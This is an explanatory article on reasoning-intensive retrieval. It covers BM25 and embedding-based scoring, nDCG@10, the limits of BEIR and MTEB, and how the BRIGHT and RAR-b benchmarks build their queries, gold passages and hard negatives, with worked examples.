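# Reasoning-intensive retrieval as a test of embedding models

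## Lexical search, embedding search and relevance that depends on inference

Reasoning-intensive retrieval is the task of finding passages that help with a query when the link between the two is an inference that is in neither. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether boiled seawater is safe to drink. The gold passage (the one a benchmark labels as relevant) is about dissolved salt, which stays behind when water boils.

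A reader has to supply some steps to connect these two texts. Seawater is bad to drink because of its salt, so boiling would make it safe only if it removed the salt. But the water leaves as steam and the salt stays behind, so what remains in the pot gets saltier the longer it boils. The answer is therefore no, and a passage about salt can establish this without mentioning drinking. Most people who remember some school chemistry go through these steps without noticing, so the passage looks obviously relevant to them. A page on how long to boil stream water on a camping trip wouldn't answer the question, but a search based on resemblance could rank it highly because it would share "boil", "water", "safe" and "drink" with the query.

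A retriever takes a query and ranks the passages in a collection, called the corpus, by estimated relevance. Web search depends on retrievers, and so does any system in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Most retrievers estimate relevance by counting shared words or comparing vectors.

### Scoring by shared words

Lexical retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the query, weighted by rarity. The standard formula is BM25, which grew out of a search system named Okapi in the 1990s. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a page from an online textbook, gives the score of a passage $d$ for a query $q$ as

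$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_{td}}{k_1\left((1-b)+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{\text{ave}}}\right)+\mathrm{tf}_{td}}$$

The sum is over the words $t$ in the query, so a word that occurs only in the passage adds nothing, and a passage with no query words scores zero.

The logarithm is the rarity weight, where $N$ is the number of passages in the corpus and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of a million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of 6.9 (using natural logarithms), while a word that occurs in 200,000 has a weight of 1.6.

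The fraction adjusts for repetition and length. $\mathrm{tf}_{td}$ counts how often the word occurs in the passage, and the constant $k_1$ controls how quickly the effect of further occurrences diminishes. For a passage of average length and $k_1 = 1.2$, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give 1.38, and ten give 1.96. The factor stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. Setting $k_1$ to zero makes the formula ignore counts, and a very large $k_1$ comes close to using the raw count.

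Longer passages tend to contain more matches because of their length, and $b$ corrects for this by comparing the passage's length $L_d$ with the average $L_{\text{ave}}$. The correction ranges from none at $b = 0$ to full at $b = 1$. With $b = 0.75$, a single occurrence in a passage twice the average length gives a factor of 0.71 instead of 1. Stanford NLP recommends $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 and $b$ at 0.75 when there is no data to tune them on. It also gives a longer version of the formula with an extra factor for words that recur within the query, which is useful when the query is a whole paragraph.

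For the seawater query, the match on "water" adds very little to the salt passage's score because the word is common. "Boil" also adds to the score if the software reduces "boiled" and "boils" to the same stem. "Salt", the word that matters most, adds nothing because it isn't in the query.

### Scoring by vectors

Matching on shared words also fails in a simpler case, when the searcher and the writer use different words for the same thing. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone asking who the bad guy is in Lord of the Rings. A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" contains the answer, but BM25 does not match "villain" to "bad guy". An embedding model can match them. Such a model, also known as a dense retriever, is a neural network that turns each text into a single vector, a list of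 numbers, so that related texts have vectors that lie close together.

The system that Karpukhin and colleagues built has two encoders, both based on the language model BERT. The encoder $E_Q$ turns a question into a vector of 768 numbers, and $E_P$ does the same for a passage. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Many embedding models instead use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which equals the dot product when both vectors have length 1.

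The query and the passage are encoded independently. No attention (the mechanism by which these networks relate words to one another) runs between them, and *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) treats this as the main contrast with models that process the two together. Independence makes the method fast. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and encoded them all in advance, so at search time they only had to encode the question and look up its nearest neighbours. But independence also restricts the method, because each passage gets a single vector before any question is asked. The vector for the passage about salt has to lie near every question the passage could help with, including questions about drinking seawater.

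Where the vectors end up depends on training. Contrastive training pulls a query's vector towards its relevant passage and pushes it away from others. The usual loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is InfoNCE. Wei and colleagues give a formula equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d\in D^-}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $d^+$ is the relevant passage, $D^-$ is a set of irrelevant passages, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability of picking the relevant passage from among all the passages. If $d^+$ scores far above the irrelevant passages, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

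A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates training on the irrelevant passages that score close to the relevant one. Suppose the relevant passage scores 0.8, an irrelevant passage on the same topic scores 0.6, and an unrelated passage scores 0.1. With $\tau = 0.1$ the three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 3. The relevant passage's fraction of the total is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, almost all of it due to the irrelevant passage on the same topic. At $\tau = 1$ the fraction would be only 0.43, and the unrelated passage would weigh more than half as much as the irrelevant one on the same topic.

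So the choice of irrelevant passages matters a good deal. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions and used each question's relevant passage as an irrelevant one for the other 127, which takes almost no extra computation because the vectors have already been computed. For each question they also added one passage that BM25 had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. A passage that is on the same topic as the query but doesn't help to answer it is called a hard negative.

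The method worked well on ordinary questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the trained model placed an answer among its first 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. It did worse than BM25 on only one of five datasets, SQuAD, where it scored 63.2% against BM25's 68.8%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is because SQuAD draws on only about 500 Wikipedia articles, and because its question writers had the passage in front of them and so reused its words. The second point applies well beyond SQuAD, since the way people write and label a dataset largely determines which kind of matching scores well on it.

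Two other designs compare the query and passage more closely but are slower. A reranker reads the query together with candidate passages from a retriever and reorders the passages. Late interaction, used by the ColBERT model, keeps one vector per token (a word or part of a word) and compares the query and passage token by token.

### Putting a number on a ranking

Most work on reasoning-intensive retrieval reports nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. A gold passage at rank $i$ contributes $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.289 at rank 10. Passages below rank 10 contribute nothing. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for a perfect ranking.

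Say a query has three gold passages, and a retriever puts two of them at ranks 2 and 7 and leaves the third somewhere beyond rank 10. Its credits are

$$\frac{1}{\log_2 3}+\frac{1}{\log_2 8}=0.631+0.333=0.964$$

A perfect ranking would have put the three gold passages at ranks 1, 2 and 3:

$$1+0.631+0.5=2.131$$

The score is 0.964 / 2.131 = 0.45. Benchmarks generally multiply scores by 100, which makes this one 45, and average them over all queries. If a query has more than ten gold passages, the perfect ranking fills all ten places with them, so a score of 100 is still possible.

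Under nDCG, a retriever that put one gold passage at rank 1 and missed the other two would score 1 / 2.131, or 47, slightly more than the retriever in the example, which found two. This scoring suits someone who needs one good explanation, but not someone assembling evidence from several sources. Wei and colleagues make a related complaint, that two models can get similar nDCG scores while retrieving quite different passages.

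### What BEIR and MTEB measured

Earlier researchers mostly trained a neural retriever on a dataset and tested it on held-out queries from the same dataset. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) measures how well retrievers perform on data they haven't trained on. It contains 18 datasets from nine tasks, including question answering, fact checking, citation prediction and duplicate-question search. The corpora range from about 3,600 documents to about 15 million. *BEIR* scores all the datasets with nDCG@10 because precision and recall ignore the order of the results, and some measures that account for order can't handle datasets that grade relevance on several levels.

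BM25, an older formula based on word counts, did surprisingly well when Thakur and colleagues tested ten systems on the BEIR benchmark. Rerankers and late interaction did best on average, and embedding models often scored below BM25. This was evidence against the idea that embeddings had made lexical retrieval obsolete. It doesn't show that embedding models were bad at inference, though, because BEIR requires very little of it.

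The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB; Muennighoff et al., 2023) tests embedding models on retrieval and on other tasks such as clustering. Its retrieval section was BEIR, so a model ranked high on the MTEB retrieval leaderboard by scoring well on the kinds of queries in BEIR.

All the datasets except one have short queries, either a single sentence or two or three keywords. The Natural Questions queries average nine words. In *BRIGHT*, the first large benchmark for reasoning-intensive retrieval, Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) give "the widest highway in North America" as a typical query from earlier benchmarks. A passage that answers it will almost certainly contain "highway" and "North America", and either "widest" or a paraphrase of it. Wang, Jiao and Liu (2026), who introduce a retriever for harder queries in *CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report*, also observe that the answer is usually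 explicit in the passage in BEIR and MTEB.

The relevance labels also favor lexical search. Annotators can't read millions of passages for every query, so they judge a shortlist, which in many datasets came from a lexical system. A relevant passage worded differently from the query may never reach an annotator, and a retriever that finds it gets no credit. When Thakur and colleagues judged the missing passages in TREC-COVID, a dataset of scientific papers about the pandemic, the scores of the non-lexical systems rose significantly.

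None of this holds for every query in BEIR. In the ArguAna dataset, the query is a whole argument, 193 words on average, and HotpotQA questions need two passages. But a retriever can score fairly well on these benchmarks by recognising the same words or a paraphrase of them. A single average over 18 datasets shows little about whether it can do more.

### Three levels and a definition

Su and colleagues sort retrieval into three levels. At level 1, matching keywords is enough, as in the query about the widest highway. Level 2 requires matching meaning, as between "bad guy" and "villain". Level 3 requires reasoning to see that a passage is relevant, as in the seawater query. They place earlier benchmarks at the first two levels and built BRIGHT for the third.

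Strictly, these levels describe a query together with a passage, not a query alone. If the corpus contained the sentence "Boiling does not make seawater safe to drink," the same question would be a level 1 search, and BM25 would easily find the passage. It is a level 3 search only when no passage states the answer in that form, so the design of the corpus matters as much as the choice of queries. Su and colleagues point out that the corpora of ordinary question-answering datasets typically include documents that answer the query directly, whereas the gold passages in BRIGHT only give information from which a user can work out an answer.

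Their formal definition starts from a query $Q$ and a corpus $\mathcal{D}=\{D_1,\dots,D_n\}$. The retriever has to find the relevant set

$$\mathcal{D}_Q^+=\{D_{Q,1}^+,\dots,D_{Q,m}^+\}\subset\mathcal{D},\qquad m\ll n$$

and every other passage, $\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{D}_Q^+$, counts as negative. Up to this point the definition would fit any retrieval task. The distinguishing condition is in words: a specific line of reasoning connects each relevant passage to the query, for instance through an underlying principle, an algorithm or a theorem, and that reasoning is typically absent from the query.

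All the difficulty is therefore in the part of the definition that isn't written in symbols. The definition sets no threshold for how much reasoning makes a query "intensive", and a threshold would be hard to write, since a step that is trivial for a chemist may be beyond someone else. The query and the passage can also share words, as the seawater pair shares "water". In practice the labels determine what counts, and in BRIGHT they are based on pages cited in answers, shared theorems or algorithms, and programming documentation.

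### Five kinds of inference

Su and colleagues describe four kinds of inference in their benchmark: deductive, analogical, causal and analytical. Wei and colleagues keep these and add numerical inference to cover later benchmarks.

In deductive cases, the passage contains a general principle and the query is an instance of it. In one BRIGHT query, a person who cuts trees into logs in winter asks how the logs can later sprout stems and leaves. The gold passage is about meristem, a plant tissue whose cells keep dividing and can turn into any other tissue. The reader has to infer that a fresh log still contains some living meristem. A hard negative for the same query is a page on sawing felled trees into firewood. It repeatedly mentions logs, branches and cutting, so its vocabulary is much closer to the query than the gold passage's, but it doesn't explain why logs sprout.

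An analogical link joins two problems that share a method. Wei and colleagues use the example of a program that computes Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. A C++ version can help someone who needs to write one in Python. This is a rather weak example of retrieval beyond similarity, because the two programs are likely to share variable names and structure. Su and colleagues give a harder case from competition mathematics, pairing problems that look different but can both be solved with the Chicken McNugget Theorem. The theorem gives the largest whole number that cannot be made by adding copies of two given numbers with no common factor. For 5 and 7, that number is 23. A problem about postage stamps and one about points in a game could both need the theorem without mentioning it.

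Causal inference here means reasoning from a symptom back to its cause. For example, a robotics programmer can't see any of the messages that the command `RCLCPP_DEBUG` should print. The gold passage is a launch file, the script that starts the robot's software. It sets the default logging level to "info", which suppresses debug messages. The file contains this cause of the fault but doesn't describe the fault itself.

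Analytical inference is needed for questions with several parts, where the passage fills a gap in the chain of reasoning. For example, a gardener asks whether to reuse the water that collects in the plates under flowerpots. To see why a passage about soluble salts is relevant, one has to infer that water draining through the soil can carry dissolved salts with it, and that each reuse can add more. The passage supplies the fact that this build-up harms plants.

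The numerical example comes from ImpliRet, a benchmark of facts left implicit in conversations. The query asks which bag costs \$1,600. In the gold passage, a Prada Galleria costs \$2,000 and a Gucci Marmont is 20% cheaper. The answer is the Gucci, since 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600, but the figure 1,600 doesn't appear in the passage. Reasoning about the query alone helps considerably in the seawater case but little here, because the arithmetic has to start from the passage. This difference affects which remedies can help.

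These categories are useful for describing examples, but they overlap. The seawater query could count as deductive, since it applies a general fact about salt to a particular pot, or as analytical, since the fact completes a longer chain of reasoning. Wei and colleagues classify the flowerpot query, which is similar in content, as analytical. Su and colleagues hope that developers can infer from gains on particular datasets which kind of reasoning their model has improved at. That seems optimistic, because they assign the kinds using representative examples from each dataset, and a dataset of biology questions may well contain more than one kind.

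### Neighbouring tasks

Several other kinds of search go beyond simple matching, and Wei and colleagues distinguish them from reasoning-intensive retrieval. In general, they argue that the query in those tasks specifies what the passage must contain, so matching exact words or surface meaning is often enough to find it.

Multi-hop retrieval looks for a chain of facts in separate documents. If someone asks where the director of a certain film was born, one passage gives the director's name and another the birthplace. The query contains the film's title, which helps a retriever find the first passage, but the second may not mention the film at all. With only the original query, the retriever lacks a link to that second passage, just as it lacks one in the seawater example. A more defensible difference between multi-hop and reasoning-intensive retrieval is that in a multi-hop search another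 passage in the corpus supplies the link, and a second search can use it, whereas no passage need contain the step from "safe to drink" to "free of salt". Even so, Wei and colleagues describe the seawater example as an "implicit multi-hop reasoning chain", and they define analytical inference partly by the need to split a problem into sub-questions, so it's probably best to treat the two tasks as overlapping.

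Instruction-following retrieval tests whether a system obeys explicit conditions in the query, such as a request for documents about apples that don't mention technology. The system doesn't have to infer these conditions. But evaluations of reasoning-intensive retrieval also rely on instructions. Many embedding models accept a short task description along with the query, and Su and colleagues told several of the models they tested to retrieve passages that "help answer the post". That phrase partly defines relevance, because a passage can resemble the post without helping to answer it. A model that uses instructions poorly could therefore score lower, regardless of how well it can make inferences.

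Long-context retrieval is hard because of scale. The relevant sentence is somewhere in a book or a long contract, and the inference that connects it to the query may be trivial. BRIGHT mostly avoids this problem by splitting web pages into short passages, but Su and colleagues also tried a version with whole pages, averaging up to 40,000 tokens. They measured recall at rank 1, the share of the relevant documents that the top result captures, because most of the datasets in that version held only a few hundred documents, too few for nDCG@10 to be stable. A low score on that version doesn't show whether the retriever missed an inference or failed to find a relevant paragraph in a very long page.

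## How BRIGHT was built from cited pages, shared theorems and documentation

BRIGHT's labels come from connections that people had already made for their own purposes. People who answer questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, link to pages that support their answers. Editors of a mathematics wiki list competition problems under the theorem used to solve them. Su and colleagues turned links and tags like these into gold passages, so nobody had to judge hundreds of thousands of passages against every query. The labels also don't depend on a shortlist from a lexical system, as many of the labels in BEIR do. The drawback is that the meaning of "relevant" depends on the original link or tag, so it differs between parts of BRIGHT.

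The current version of BRIGHT has 1,384 queries in 12 datasets. Other published totals include 1,322 in the first release of June 2024 and 1,398 in the abstract of the ICLR 2025 paper. Most of the growth since the first release comes from a new dataset of theorem statements.

The passage counts in the table below come from *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which audited the corpora. The query counts and the averages in the last column follow from figures in Hakari-Bench's *NanoBRIGHT*, a version of the benchmark with smaller corpora.

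| Dataset | Queries | Passages in corpus | Gold passages per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 103 | 57,359 | 3.6 |
| Earth Science | 116 | 121,249 | 5.0 |
| Economics | 103 | 50,220 | 7.8 |
| Psychology | 101 | 52,835 | 6.9 |
| Robotics | 101 | 61,961 | 5.1 |
| Stack Overflow | 117 | 107,081 | 4.1 |
| Sustainable Living | 108 | 60,792 | 5.3 |
| LeetCode | 142 | 413,932 | 1.8 |
| Pony | 112 | 7,894 | 19.8 |
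| AoPS | 111 | 188,002 | 4.7 |
| TheoremQA, questions | 194 | 188,002 | 2.3 |
| TheoremQA, theorems | 76 | 23,839 | 2.0 |

Hakari-Bench seems to have merged duplicate passages, since its Pony corpus has 6,183 passages, the same as the number of distinct passages that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues counted. Some of these averages are therefore lower than those in Su and colleagues' description of the dataset (its data card), which gives an average of 22.5 gold passages per query for Pony and 7.0 for Stack Overflow.

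### From a forum post to gold passages

The first seven datasets in the table come from StackExchange. Annotators went through the posts on each site from newest to oldest. They kept a post only if it had an answer that linked to a web page and had either been accepted by the asker or received more than five votes.

The data card reproduces the post that became the flowerpot query. The poster hoped that reusing the water would also keep mosquitoes from breeding in it. An answer with seven votes says that salts build up in the soil and harm plants in the long term, recommends fresh water or rainwater, and links to a page with more detail. That page supplied the gold passages. Su and colleagues left the answer out of the data. If the corpus had included it, this would no longer have been a level 3 search.

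For each page linked in a popular answer, the annotator had to write down why it was relevant to the post and what reasoning a person would need to see this, and discarded the link if there was nothing to write. Two expert reviewers then checked each remaining pair of post and page, which stayed in the dataset only if the annotator and both reviewers agreed.

This procedure removes links to product pages or funny pictures, but it may not remove easy queries, because someone who already knows that a page is relevant can nearly always write a sentence of reasoning that leads to it. The data card doesn't set a minimum amount of reasoning. It says that relevance can be subjective and advises readers to ignore marginal differences between models.

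The annotators then used crude rules to split each page into passages, cutting at blank lines, at the "#" marks that begin Markdown headings, or after a fixed number of tokens. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHT+*, a cleaned-up version of the StackExchange corpora, show a passage that still contains the website's "Home" and "Contact Us" links, and a sentence about rising prices that is split between two passages after "Since then, it". Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that 36.5% of the Robotics passages had fewer than five tokens and 3.6% had none. About 38% of the Stack Overflow passages were extra copies of other passages.

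The corpus sizes in the table overstate how much a retriever has to sort through. When Chen and colleagues had a language model remove the clutter and split the pages where the topic changed, the 511,497 StackExchange passages became 18,187. Many of the originals were menu items and fragments that couldn't have been relevant to any query, although a retriever could still rank them highly.

Splitting also explains why most of these queries have several gold passages. By Hakari-Bench's count, the 749 StackExchange queries have 4,014 gold passages but only 909 gold pages, or about 1.2 pages per query and 4.4 passages per page. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, also note that a query's gold passages typically come from one or two web pages. A query with eight gold passages may well need only one idea that a single page explains at length.

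### Insects, lamps and two kinds of cause

One Biology query comes from someone who read in an article that heat can't be what attracts insects to lights, because LED lamps give off very little infrared radiation and still trap vast numbers of insects. The asker doubts this and suggests that insects may have evolved to associate light with heat, and so fly towards a lamp "expecting" warmth even when there is none.

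Three of the five gold passages are from a page on phototaxis, the movement of an organism towards or away from light, and the other two are from a page on proximate and ultimate causation. A proximate cause is the immediate trigger of a behaviour, such as a stimulus the animal senses, while an ultimate cause is the evolutionary reason the animal responds that way.

To see that the second page helps, a reader has to notice that the article and the asker are addressing different questions. The LED evidence rules out heat as the trigger for the insects' behaviour. The asker is suggesting why a response to light might have evolved, and both could be right. LED lamps are no evidence against the asker's suggestion, because the insects' ancestors never encountered them. The query contains neither "proximate" nor "ultimate", and a passage can explain the distinction between proximate and ultimate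 causes without mentioning lamps. The annotator describes the reasoning less precisely, noting only that the document helps to distinguish attraction to heat from evolved behaviour.

The phototaxis page is much easier to find. Insects flying towards a light are practically a textbook case of phototaxis, so an embedding model that had learned the term could match the query to the page by meaning alone. On Su and colleagues' three-level scale, this query has gold passages at both level 2 and level 3. A retriever could score respectably on it without finding the distinction that answers the question.

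The record for this query lists passages 0, 3 and 4 of the phototaxis page as gold, but not 1 or 2. So a passage didn't count as gold just because it was on a cited page.

### Hard negatives from Google

For each post, the annotators also searched Google using either the post's title or keywords written by a language model. They collected up to five pages that overlapped heavily with the post in words or meaning but didn't provide what the poster needed. These pages were split in the same way as the cited ones and added to the same corpus.

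The insect post is titled "Claim in article about why insects are attracted to light". A search like that would typically find a page advising homeowners which bulbs to put on a porch. The page would mention insects, light, attraction, LEDs and probably heat, and its vector would lie close to the query's. But it would cover only what insects fly towards, so it would not help the asker separate the trigger from its evolutionary origin.

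These pages make up a large part of the corpus. The whole-page version of Biology has 498 pages by Hakari-Bench's count, and at most 134 are gold, which leaves about 3.5 other pages for each query. If Su and colleagues had filled the corpus with random biology pages, a retriever could have found the causation page fairly easily, since few other pages would have been about the evolution of behaviour.

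The annotators picked the negatives because they resembled the query, and they didn't pick the gold passages that way, so the test is arguably biased against methods that rank by resemblance. A low score on BRIGHT is therefore weak evidence of how the same retriever would do in a corpus without such negatives. But the negatives are pages that a real search engine returned for a real question, and anyone who searched the web for the answer would have had to get past them too.

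Another weakness is that the procedure depends on which page the answerer linked to. Thousands of pages explain salt in potting soil, and the flowerpot answer links to one of them. If an equally good explanation entered the corpus through another query, it would count as irrelevant to the flowerpot query.

### Programming: manuals and shared algorithms

The Pony queries in BRIGHT are coding problems to be solved in Pony, a little-used programming language. The gold passages are the parts of the documentation that explain the syntax the program needs. Say the task is to add up the even numbers in a list. The program has to go through the list, test each number and keep a running total, so the programmer needs to know how to write loops, conditions and variables in Pony. The task description mentions none of these. A person has to sketch the program first, at least mentally, and then look up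 each construct in it.

This is why Pony has by far the most gold passages per query, and why a task's subject has little bearing on which passages are relevant to it. A passage on loops is useful for nearly any task that repeats something, whether the task is about prices or chess pieces. As Hakari-Bench notes, many Pony tasks share vocabulary but not the relevant language behaviour.

LeetCode is a website of programming exercises. Each query is an exercise, and its gold passages are solved exercises that use the same algorithm. Su and colleagues took these links from tags on the site. They also had GPT-4 and human annotators sort the exercises into three categories by how far each was grounded in the real world. The lowest category was for exercises described only in programming terms, such as "linked list" or "binary search". The middle category was for stock settings, such as finding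 a needle in a haystack, and the highest was for less common ones, such as planting trees or the heights of buildings.

The exercises are sorted this way because one described in programming terms often reveals which algorithm it needs, while one about trees or buildings leaves the reader to work that out. "Longest Palindromic Substring", which the data card gives as a sample of the site's content, would fall into the lowest category.

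Suppose that balloons float in front of a wall, each covering a stretch of it, and the task is to burst them all with as few arrows as possible. One solution is to sort the balloons by their right ends and repeatedly shoot at the right end of the first one still intact. Sorting by end and working through in order also works for fitting the most talks into one conference room. Another exercise, which asks in which order to burst a row of balloons to win the most coins, is usually solved by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. The conference problem is therefore the useful match for the arrow problem, even though the coin problem has more similar wording.

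### Mathematics: shared techniques and theorems

AoPS stands for Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics with a large wiki. Each annotator took an area, such as geometry or number theory, and looked for wiki pages that covered a theorem or technique and linked to at least two competition problems. A page needed at least two so that one could serve as the query and another as a gold passage. If a page links to five problems, each can be a query with the other four as its gold passages.

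A problem doesn't always have a single technique, though. The data card includes a competition problem that asks for the last digit of

$$222{,}222-22{,}222-2{,}222-222-22-2$$

The wiki's solution uses only last digits. The five numbers being subtracted all end in 2, so their sum ends in 0, and the answer ends in 2. But the full subtraction is also easy to do by hand, and gives 197,532. Because the technique belongs to a solution rather than to the problem, a label based on it depends on which solution the wiki's editors had in mind. A retriever that returned a problem solved by another valid method would get no credit.

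TheoremQA is an older collection of university-level questions that each depend on a known theorem. Many of the questions use the same formal vocabulary as the theorem, which would make them too easy to match, so Su and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite them as applied scenarios. An annotator checked that each new version was solvable and kept the original's reasoning steps and final answer. If a version failed, the annotator corrected it where possible and otherwise discarded it.

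A constructed example shows how such a rewrite affects a search. Suppose the original question is how many ways there are to colour the corners of a square with three colours, counting rotations of a colouring as the same. In the rewritten version, a potter divides a round plate into quarters and covers each quarter with one of three glazes. Two plates have the same design if one can be turned to match the other. How many designs are there?

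Without the rule about turning, there would be $3^4 = 81$. To allow for the turns, one can use Burnside's lemma, which gives the number of different designs as an average. For each possible turn, count the plates that look the same after it, and then average these counts over all the turns. A turn of zero leaves all 81 plates unchanged. A quarter turn leaves only the three plates with a single glaze unchanged, and so does a three-quarter turn. A half turn leaves a plate unchanged if opposite quarters match, which is true of $3^2 = 9$ plates. So the number of designs is

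$$\frac{81+3+9+3}{4}=24$$

A gold passage for this query would be a solved problem about painting the faces of a cube in three colours, where cubes that differ only by a rotation count as the same. It doesn't mention a potter, plate or glaze, but the same method solves the query. A hard negative would be a problem about a potter who glazes four plates in a row, each in one of three glazes. It shares nearly every noun with the query, but it is solved by multiplication, and a reader who applied that method to the query would incorrectly answer 81. The two passages differ in whether different arrangements can count as the same one. In the query, this condition appears only in a sentence about turning a plate, which has little effect on word overlap or overall topic.

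AoPS and the TheoremQA questions share a corpus of 188,002 passages, which also includes problems from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems. For each question, the other problems in the corpus serve as negatives, so no one has to search Google for them.

The last dataset uses the same kind of query, but its passages are theorem statements from ProofWiki, an online collection of definitions and proofs. For the potter's query, the gold passage would be the lemma, stated in terms of a finite group acting on a set and the number of its orbits. To recognise that the lemma is relevant, one has to see the four turns of the plate as a group and the designs as its orbits. The wording of query and passage probably differs more here than anywhere else in BRIGHT.

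The labels in this dataset also rest more heavily on a model's judgement. GPT-4 verified whether a ProofWiki statement applied to a question, and Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of humans. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The kappa was 0.62. If both sides had said "relevant" half of the time, chance agreement would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.62 would mean that they agreed in 81% of cases. That is decent agreement for this kind of judgement, but the dataset has only 76 queries and 151 gold labels, so a few dozen doubtful labels would matter.

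### Three relations in one average

BRIGHT's labels thus cover at least three relations between a query and a gold passage. In the StackExchange datasets, the passage explains something that a person found helpful enough to cite. In LeetCode, AoPS and the TheoremQA questions, it is another problem solved by the same method. In Pony, it describes syntax that the solution needs. The theorem statements could add a fourth, between a problem and the general rule it falls under.

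Of these relations, sharing a method works in both directions, so if one competition problem is gold for another, the reverse should also hold. Citation works in only one direction, since the page on causation helps with the insect question, but the insect question would be an odd result for someone who wanted to learn about causation. In Pony, the same few passages can be relevant to a large share of the queries. There's no obvious reason why a model that is good at one of these relations should be good at the others. When Zhao and colleagues extended BRIGHT, they kept only the StackExchange part, arguing that the coding and theorem datasets rely heavily on specialised syntax or formal logic and are less suited to testing general-purpose reasoning.

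nDCG@10 also treats the datasets unequally, because the number of gold passages affects how much a single hit is worth. Take a retriever that puts one gold passage at rank 1 and nothing else of use in its top ten. On a LeetCode query with two gold passages, it scores 61. On a Pony query with ten or more, it scores 22. Pony's gold passages are far less rare, at about one in 350 passages against one in 230,000 for LeetCode, but a good score on Pony requires finding a lot of them.

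The leaderboard score is the average nDCG@10 over the 12 datasets: seven from StackExchange, three on theorems and two on coding. Since every dataset has the same weight, each of the 76 queries about theorem statements counts about two and a half times as much as each of the 194 TheoremQA queries about solved problems.

The same improvement in the average can therefore come from different datasets. A model that gained 12 points on each of the three theorem datasets and nothing elsewhere would raise its average by 3 points, and so would a model that gained about 5 points on each of the seven StackExchange datasets. The first might have learned to recognise the theorems behind word problems, and the second to find background reading for people's questions. BM25's scores also vary considerably between the groups. The version that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used as their baseline averages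 14.8 overall, with 17.6 on StackExchange, 16.5 on coding and 7.2 on theorems.

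## Other ways to build such a test: answer keys, generated text, law and medicine

BRIGHT reuses existing links and tags, so its builders had little control over which inference a query needs. Other groups have taken labels from exam answer keys, inserted the relevant facts into generated text, or drawn on the work of lawyers and doctors.

### Searching for the answer itself

Reasoning tests for language models come with an answer key, which can serve as relevance labels. *RAR-b* (Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed, 2024) converts 17 such datasets into 12 retrieval tasks with 45,745 queries. Each query is a question from one of the datasets. The corpus is all the answers in that dataset, right and wrong, and the gold passage is the correct answer.

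In one query from ARC, a set of school science questions, an astronomer observes that a planet rotates faster after a meteorite impact, and the question is what effect this will most likely have. The gold passage is "Planetary days will become shorter." The model has to rank it above more than 9,000 other answers, most of them only a few words long.

Xiao and colleagues tested retrievers in two settings. In the full-dataset setting, the retriever searches the whole pool and gets an nDCG@10 score. In the multiple-choice setting, it ranks only the original question's two to four options, and its accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct option comes first.

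Comparing the two settings exposed a shortcut in WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank to fill. In one sentence, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the blank stands for the one who always gets the easier cases. Both options are names in the sentence, so a retriever can bring both to the top of the pool by matching words. If it then ordered the two names at random, it would score (1 + 0.631) / 2 on average, or about 82 out of 100, without understanding the sentence. Contriever, an embedding model trained on spans of text without labelled pairs, scored 47.1 in the full pool, well above the 29.1 of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. With only the two options to rank, Contriever was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance.

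The best embedding model overall was GritLM, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, at 29.0. This score is a geometric mean (for $n$ tasks, the $n$th root of the product of the scores), which keeps a few easy tasks from dominating. GritLM scored 82 on mathematics and 84 on code, but 27 on ARC and 7 on questions about social situations. It probably did better on competition mathematics than on ARC's school science because the mathematics answers are full worked solutions, which tend to repeat the objects and numbers in the problem. Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect in code. The embedding model Instructor-XL scored 91.5 when the gold passage repeated the opening lines of a function from the query, but 37.4 when the passage contained only the rest of the function, which is the version they kept.

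Scores were close to zero where the answer shares nothing with the question. One task requires date arithmetic, such as finding the date six years and four months after November 1185. The vector for that question would have to be closer to the vector for "Mar, 1192" than to the vectors for thousands of other dates. GritLM scored 7.2, and no other model reached 4. The results don't include BM25, but there is little reason to expect it to do better.

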